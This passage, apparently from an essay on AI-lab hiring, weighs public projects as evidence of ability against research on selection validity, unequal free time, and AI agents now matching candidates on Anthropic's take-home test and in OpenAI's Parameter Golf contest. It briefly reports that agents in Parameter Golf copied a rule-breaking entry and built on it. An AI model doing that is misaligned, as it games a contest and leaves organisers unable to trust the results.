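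Lambert's two colleagues, like Douglas, Bricken and Jordan, all got the job, and some invented numbers show how far such stories can mislead. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lab and 50 of them are able to do the job. Of those 50, 20% have a strong public project, which makes 10 people. Of the other 950, only 1% have one, which makes 9.5 on average. The chance that an applicant with a project is able is then:

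10 / (10 + 9.5) ≈ 51%

An applicant picked at random has a 5% chance of being able. Having a project raises the odds many times over, so a recruiter would be right to call everyone who has one. But calling only those applicants would miss 40 of the 50 able ones, who have no project.

The lack of a project is also very weak evidence against someone. Of the about 980 applicants without one, 40 are able, and that rate of 4.1% is only slightly below the 5% for the whole pool. If the lab wants to hire 30 able people, it has to find at least 20 of them in some other way. Most of its new staff would then have no public project, even though having one is excellent evidence of ability.

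The real shares could be very different from these. A lab could easily count how many of its applicants have public projects, but it would struggle to find out how many able people it had turned away, because it never sees them work.

### Research on hiring methods

Psychologists who study hiring measure how well a method works by its validity, the correlation between people's scores on it and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores don't predict performance at all, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. But employers only have performance records for people they hired. If they used the scores to choose whom to hire, the low scorers are missing from the data, and the measured correlation is too small.

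For decades, researchers corrected for this by adjusting their estimates upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), argued that the adjustments had been far too large. In about 80% of the studies, researchers had tested existing employees whom the employer had chosen by another method, so few low scorers were missing. They calculated that the spread of test scores among employees is at least 90% of the spread among applicants if the test and the employer's method correlate at 0.5 or less and the employer hired more than one applicant in ten.

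The follow-up paper *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the old estimates alongside the new ones. The percentages in the table show, for each new estimate, the chance that someone who scores in the top half also performs in the top half. That chance would be 50% if scores were unrelated to performance. The calculation assumes that scores and performance follow a joint bell curve.

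| Method | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, 2022 estimate | Top-half scorers who perform in the top half | Black–White score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.54 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% | 0.67 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% | 0.79 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% | 0.32 |
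| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% | 0.49 |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers by the same rules. This is now the best single method on average, but its validity varies a lot. In about one setting in ten it falls below 0.18, which is worse than the average for an unstructured interview. No method is very good alone, so it makes sense for labs to combine several. Sackett and colleagues averaged the validity of every combination of one to five common methods and got 0.47.

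The comparison doesn't include public projects or portfolios. The nearest entry is the work sample test, in which a candidate does part of the job while the employer watches. This similarity favours projects, because Sackett and colleagues conclude that methods which sample the work itself tend to do better than measures of general traits. That conclusion would also count against choosing people by olympiad medals, if a medal works like a mental ability test. But the gap between work sample tests (0.33) and ability tests (0.31) is tiny, although a newer estimate for ability tests is lower, at 0.23. Work sample tests also give everyone the same task under the same conditions, whereas people choose their own projects, take as long as they like and may have help. Contests are closer to work sample tests in that respect.

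Sackett and colleagues add that work samples don't generally suit entry-level jobs where people learn the skills after they start, as Douglas partly did at Google. The numbers are only a rough guide to what works at frontier labs, because the studies cover ordinary jobs and the labs may well take far fewer than one applicant in ten.

Employers do look at public code, whether or not it is a valid way to judge candidates. *Activity traces and signals in software developer recruitment and hiring* (Marlow and Dabbish, 2013) is an early account of employers using GitHub profiles to judge developers. For *The Open Source Resume*, Saha, D'Andria and Menezes (2025) interviewed 20 American hiring managers about entry-level software jobs, asking what a résumé would have to contain for them to feel it had been a mistake not to interview the candidate. Problem solving came up in 17 of the interviews,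 initiative in 14, teamwork in 13 and knowledge of particular technologies in only 10.

The managers were fairly specific about how open-source work could demonstrate these qualities. Many wanted to see six to ten solved issues of varying difficulty. For initiative, one asked for a fix to a problem nobody had assigned, which is close to what Douglas means by agency. For teamwork, one wanted two cases in which the candidate had acted on critical feedback about a proposed change, which a finished repository with a single author can't show.

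To discourage polite answers, Saha and colleagues had each manager sign a promise to interview a set number of students who met the criteria. The promises covered about 100 students in all, and they make the answers more believable than those in an ordinary survey. But the managers promised only interviews, not jobs. The researchers also run an open-source programme for students, and they found the managers through partner companies, meetups and their own contacts.

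A much larger poll is less informative. *What signals companies look for in candidates*, a chapter of Chip Huyen's guide to machine-learning interviews, reports her Twitter poll on which signal matters most in screening machine-learning engineers. More than half of the 2,458 respondents chose GitHub or Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests, while 22% chose previous employers, 15% referrals and 10% the name of the school. People could vote even if they had never hired anyone, and the most popular answer combines open-source code with contest results.

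Feinberg's remark about widely adopted repositories raises the question of how much adoption reveals about the person who wrote the code. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) studied this using public GitHub records from 2015 to 2025. The study covered 908,000 people who had contributed to repositories that publish packages, which are software that other programs can build on. It measured the impact of each person's work on a repository by how many other packages came to depend on it, directly or through one intermediary, and compared it with work from the same year and programming community. After five years, 63% of the works had no dependents.

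Ibrahim and Zaki then tested whether people who had one success tended to have others. They calculated *r*(*k*), the correlation between the impacts of two works by the same person that were *k* places apart in that person's career, and fitted a curve to it:

*r*(*k*) = *A* + *Bρ*ᵏ

The first term, *A*, stays the same however far apart the works are, so it reflects something lasting about the person. The second shrinks as *k* grows, because *ρ* is less than 1, which would fit a success drawing attention to the next few projects before the attention fades. In the main analysis, the lasting part accounted for only about a fifth of the persistence in people's impact, and even that fifth reflects fame and position on the platform as well as skill. The timing of a person's biggest hit was close to random.

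Most of these people were not applying for research jobs, and the number of other packages that depend on a package is a crude measure of its quality. Still, an employer who judges applicants by the popularity of their repositories is partly rewarding luck and momentum. Reading an applicant's code, or asking why they built it that way, should give better evidence of what they could do next.

### Who can afford a public project

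A public project takes free time, and some people have much more of it than others. Douglas said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he was lucky to be at a stage of life when he could work every hour of the week without many sacrifices. He contrasted himself with colleagues at Google who go home to their families and who keep huge systems running, often with little thanks or publicity. He described their work as extremely valuable, but a lab searching blogs and repositories would not find it.

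Family income seems to affect who gets internships. Saha and colleagues cite figures showing that most American computing students from households with incomes above $150,000 do an internship before they graduate, compared with 35% of those from households with incomes below $100,000. Some of the poorer students have paid jobs or look after relatives. Open-source work could narrow the gap because it is easier to fit around these duties and anyone can start without a recruiter's approval. But it is usually unpaid, and a student who already works evenings to cover their fees can't also keep Douglas's hours of 10pm to 2am.

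Access to computing power is another barrier. Lambert has seen more people succeed through open-source code than through open research groups, but he still calls such successes remarkably rare. He says this is partly because most people lack the hardware to add meaningful code to the popular language-model libraries. He suggests a $4,000 desktop machine for running small models, but that is a lot of money for most students.

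Employment contracts can also keep good work private. An engineer at a bank or a closed lab may have solved harder problems than any on their GitHub page but have no right to publish the work. GitLab (2018), a company that makes tools for sharing code, suggested that employers could ask such candidates for code samples, hold a panel interview, set a take-home test (as Anthropic's performance team has done) or offer some contract work. A take-home test still takes the candidate an evening or a weekend, but that is much less time than months of unpaid research.

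Ibrahim and Zaki cite earlier studies in which maintainers accepted pull requests at different rates depending on the contributor's apparent gender and country, and favoured contributors from their own country. An employer who counts accepted pull requests would inherit those preferences.

This lends some support to Douglas's defence of standard interviews, which he summed up as "debiasing". American data from Sackett and colleagues also support him up to a point. The difference between the average scores of White and Black candidates is 0.23 standard deviations for structured interviews and 0.32 for unstructured ones, so the more predictive kind of interview also has the smaller gap. The gap for work sample tests is much larger, at 0.67. Anthropic's technical interviews use live coding, which may be closer to a work sample than to a structured conversation, although candidates can look things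 up. Whether an interview removes bias therefore depends a good deal on what the interviewer asks candidates to do.

Robin Grell's experience shows that even code a lab relies on may not get its maintainer hired. Grell, a master's student in Germany, maintains enigo, an open-source library with more than 300,000 downloads that lets a program move the mouse and press keys on several operating systems. According to Agentic Web's *The opensource code that powers Claude's computer control*, Anthropic used enigo in a then-unreleased feature of its Claude desktop app. Anthropic rejected Grell's application for a job that would have involved working on the library.

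Agentic Web attributes Anthropic's rejection of Grell to automated screening, but that is an outsider's inference, and Anthropic may simply have had stronger applicants. The job was also in engineering, not research. Grell's blog post about the rejection reached the front page of the forum Hacker News in 2025. Technology chiefs at several AI companies then got in touch, and he received offers of consulting work. So his public writing got him noticed, but only when he wrote about being turned down. He also spoke to people at Anthropic, but nothing came of it.

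Other unsuccessful applicants may never learn whether anyone opened the link to their project. Anthropic says it can't give feedback on résumés or interviews, and it asks people to wait 12 months before applying again unless their experience or skills have materially changed.

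## Does a public project still prove ability when AI agents can do much of the work?

### Anthropic's take-home test

The fullest public account of this problem is Tristan Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, which Anthropic published in January 2026. It describes the company's take-home test (a timed task that candidates do alone) for performance engineers, who make its models run fast. In November 2023 Hume asked on Twitter for people to email his team. More promising candidates replied than his colleagues had time to interview, so he spent two weeks writing the test.

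Candidates rewrite a slow program to finish in as few clock cycles as possible on an imaginary chip, which Hume simulates in Python. The program sends a batch of inputs down a branching tree, one step at a time. But the chip, which resembles Google's TPUs, can carry out several operations per cycle and apply one operation to many numbers at once, so a good solution keeps all the chip's parts busy. Hume avoided deep learning so that candidates wouldn't need to know any. He gave them four hours and let them use AI, as they would on the job.

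About 1,000 people took the test over the next year and a half, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic. Hume says it was especially valuable for candidates with little experience on paper. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, and Anthropic was confident enough to hire them because of their scores. A student with no public project could show in an afternoon some of the skill that Boehm took six weekends to show in a worklog. Hume's evidence that the test predicts performance is weaker. He cites the top scorer of the first batch, who soon worked around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch, but that is one person, and Anthropic never saw how the people it rejected would have performed.

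By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by giving the whole test to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code with little human direction). A new model, Claude Opus 4, then beat almost all the candidates. Hume found the point in the test where Claude Opus 4 began to struggle, made that the new starting point and cut the time limit to two hours.

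This worked for several months, until Hume tried Claude Opus 4.5. It reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped because it thought the chip's memory prevented further improvement. Most people make the same mistake. Once Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found the trick it had missed. After two hours it had matched the best human score, set by someone who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model. A more rigorous trial confirmed that it could beat people within two hours.

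Hume didn't want to ban AI, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce. If candidates had to beat Claude by a wide margin, their best strategy might be to sit back and watch, because they spend about half of the two hours reading the problem and Claude is far ahead by then. He tried a harder problem from his own work, but Opus 4.5 solved that too, probably because engineers had struggled with the same problem on many kinds of chip and Claude had learned from their solutions. The replacement that worked was a set of puzzles with a tiny, odd instruction set, inspired by Zachtronics programming games. The puzzles come without debugging tools, and part of the test is deciding whether to build some.

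The puzzles look much less like the job, which Hume regrets, writing that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". Anthropic's performance engineers now spend their time on hard debugging, system design, checking that systems are correct and simplifying Claude's code, none of which is easy to test objectively in two hours. A public project has more room for that kind of work. Hume also reports that early puzzle scores match the calibre of candidates' past work. He evidently still trusts past work as a measure of ability, though much of it probably dates from before agents were this good.

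Anthropic then released the original test as an open challenge with no time limit. It invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles, Claude's best score when Opus 4.5 launched, to email the team their code and a résumé. In effect, the challenge is a public project set by the employer. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, the guide to an unofficial leaderboard, lists the scores of some later models.

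| Solver | Time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Best person in the timed test | 2 hours | About 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| GLM 5.2 | 48 hours | 1,404 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved set-up | Many hours | 1,363 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 |

The scores for GLM 5.2, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from single runs, and Paradigm warns that others may not be able to reproduce them. Even so, Fable 5 scored a third below Anthropic's threshold after one instruction, so a score of 1,450 now shows little more than access to a good model. In January, before Fable 5, Hume wrote that the fastest human solution was much faster than any Claude had produced.

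*Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, a blogger's account of an attempt, shows how hard it is to judge ability from a score. The blogger cut the cycle count from 20,000 to 2,700 through repeated attempts at pipelining, which means starting on the next batch of inputs before finishing the last. Guiding Claude Code to write the pipelining brought the count into the 1,500s, about what Opus 4.5 reached unaided. An employer who saw only the score couldn't tell what the blogger had added, but the write-up makes that much clearer.

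### Parameter Golf

OpenAI met similar difficulties in a contest called Parameter Golf, which ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026. Participants had ten minutes on eight H100 chips to train the best language model they could, and the weights and training code together had to fit into 16 MB. The score was the average number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of text it hadn't seen, so lower was better. OpenAI's baseline scored 1.2244. According to *OpenAI Parameter Golf*, by Runpod, which supplied the computing, participants reached 1.1228 within five days and the winner finished at 1.0565, so about 60% of the improvement came in the first five days.

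OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that more than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 entries, and that the vast majority mentioned using coding agents. OpenAI's terms excluded entries "generated by a macro, bot, or other automated means", but the company evidently didn't apply this to agents, which it praised for making experiments cheaper. On some days hundreds of entries arrived, more than staff could inspect, so OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to build a bot that flagged entries for human review.

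Many entries were small changes to whatever was leading at the time, so good and bad ideas both spread quickly. When an entry that broke the rules got an unusually strong score, other agents sometimes copied the invalid idea and kept building on it.

This copying made it harder to say who deserved credit. OpenAI singled out one entry for its judgement about which existing improvements mattered. The entry combined improvements from at least two earlier ones and then made a deeper model work. Such judgement is useful in a researcher, but an employer can't tell from the code alone whether it came from the contestant or the agent.

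OpenAI still called the contest "a meaningful talent discovery surface" that could reveal taste and persistence. Runpod says standout participants could be invited to interview, with a view to joining the June cohort of early-career researchers. Neither company has published how many participants got an interview or a job, so outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim. The contest terms described the leaderboard ranking as entertainment and gave OpenAI sole discretion over any opportunities, regardless of results. Its staff could therefore at least read the entries and consider more than the ranking.

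### What happens when projects get cheaper

In the invented example, 20% of the 50 able applicants and 1% of the other 950 had a strong public project, so someone with a project had a 51% chance of being able. Suppose agents raise the shares to 40% and 5%. Now 20 able people and 47.5 others have a project:

20 / (20 + 47.5) ≈ 30%

A project is weaker evidence of ability than it used to be, but an applicant who has one is still six times as likely to be able as an applicant picked at random. A recruiter who calls everyone with a project now finds 20 able people instead of 10, but has to make about 68 calls instead of 20.

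A conversation about the project could make up for the loss. If 90% of the able people and 20% of the others can explain their project well, 18 able people and 9.5 others pass. About 65% of those who pass are able, a higher share than with the project alone before agents. The result depends heavily on how well interviewers can tell a real explanation from a rehearsed one.

In Spence's model, a signal can separate strong workers from weak ones only if it takes the weak ones more effort. If agents cut the effort to a tenth for everyone, employers can demand ten times as much of the signal and still separate the two groups. But if agents help weaker workers more, until both groups need the same effort, no threshold can work, because any amount worth producing for one group is worth producing for the other. Raising the bar worked for Hume after Opus 4, but raising it again after Opus 4.5 didn't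 help, because weak and strong candidates could both get a top score by delegating.

Written applications have already lost some of their value as evidence of ability. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short jobs. Galdin explains in the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable. Before language models, employers were willing to pay more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, but afterwards they weren't. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired the top fifth of workers 19% less often and the bottom fifth 14% more often than in the market before language models.

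Other measured effects are smaller. In experiments that Columbia Business School describes, generative AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less-qualified ones. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved the letters of weaker applicants most, but these applicants didn't get more interviews because the improvement was mainly in standard passages that recruiters give little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models valued good letters more when people had written them themselves.

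A research project is harder to fake than a cover letter because other people can run the code, but this only helps if someone actually runs it. An accepted pull request used to guarantee that at least one other person had checked the code. Some maintainers no longer want to review code from outsiders. In January 2026, after a rise in AI-written pull requests, Steve Ruiz, the founder of the drawing tool tldraw, announced that the project would automatically close pull requests from outsiders.

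### What people can still show

Agents also help people who could not have worked the hours Douglas did. Someone with two free evenings a week can now attempt an experiment that would once have taken months, especially if a sponsor pays for the chips. Parameter Golf participants redeemed about 2,700 credit codes and spent $249,550, or about $92 per code. At the price Karpathy quoted, $92 pays for about 23 ten-minute runs on eight H100s.

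However, the model a person uses makes a large difference. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. When an employer compares two applicants' projects, part of the difference may come from which models the applicants paid to use.

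Agents are weaker at choosing what to work on. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a good question for a project is therefore still some evidence of a person's ability, at least for now. Arora already judges students' notebooks on this basis.

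Checking results may have become a more valuable skill too. In Parameter Golf, a contestant who noticed that a submission with a spectacular score broke the rules showed more understanding than one whose agent copied it. A write-up can also show understanding if it explains how the author tested the result and what would have proved it wrong.

A long public record is also harder to produce on demand than a single repository, because it shows how someone responded to criticism and changed their mind over several years. Work from before capable agents, such as Boehm's 2022 worklog, is particularly convincing because an agent couldn't have written it. But this favours people who are already established, since a student starting now can't have a record from that period.

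Employers can avoid some of these problems by watching people work. According to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, safety organisations learn far more from having worked with someone, or from a trusted colleague's endorsement, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. If agents make finished work less informative, fellowships that let a lab observe someone for four months should become more important.

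### Kernels and speedruns

Feinberg's advice in May 2026 assumed that models couldn't yet do kernel work, though Aster had already set a speedrun record in February by refining kernels. In November, METR's report on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models succeed about half the time at work that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

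These tasks are tidier than a job at a lab. Hume's chip is a simulation with an exact score, whereas a real kernel has to work on real hardware inside a huge codebase. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from METR's data with figures from inside the labs. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Performance engineers still have plenty to do. But Feinberg's claim is now a poor reason to choose a kernel as a project, because a fast kernel no longer shows that the person who published it could have written it themselves. An explanation of why the first version was slow and how they checked the final one would be better evidence.

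The NanoGPT speedrun has changed in a similar way. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that spent two weeks on a version of the contest in which entrants try to reach the target loss in fewer training steps, mostly by changing the optimiser. The agents did about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours of H200 chip time. The better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. Fable 5 has since got down to 2,726, according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. Few students could pay for a search on that scale, so a place in the record table may now depend as much on an entrant's computing budget as on their ideas. METR also uses a budget version of the speedrun to test new models.

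### Fewer openings and fewer papers

A project can prove ability and still not lead to a job if the lab can get the same work done more cheaply. In July 2026 Noam Brown said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. He was speaking to The Information, which also reported that internships at OpenAI were likely to be scarce. A project that shows someone is as good as a typical intern may therefore be less useful than it was when Douglas and Bricken gave their advice.

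Brown has also pointed out that labs publish less than they used to, which leaves outsiders with less to build on. Jordan could improve on a Google paper because Google had published it. Someone who tries the same today may spend months on a problem a lab has already solved in private. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

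Lambert argues in Interconnects that public work is particularly good for a career when the industry is so closed. That fits his own experience at Ai2, but the benefit is smaller for an outsider who first needs a recent result to extend.
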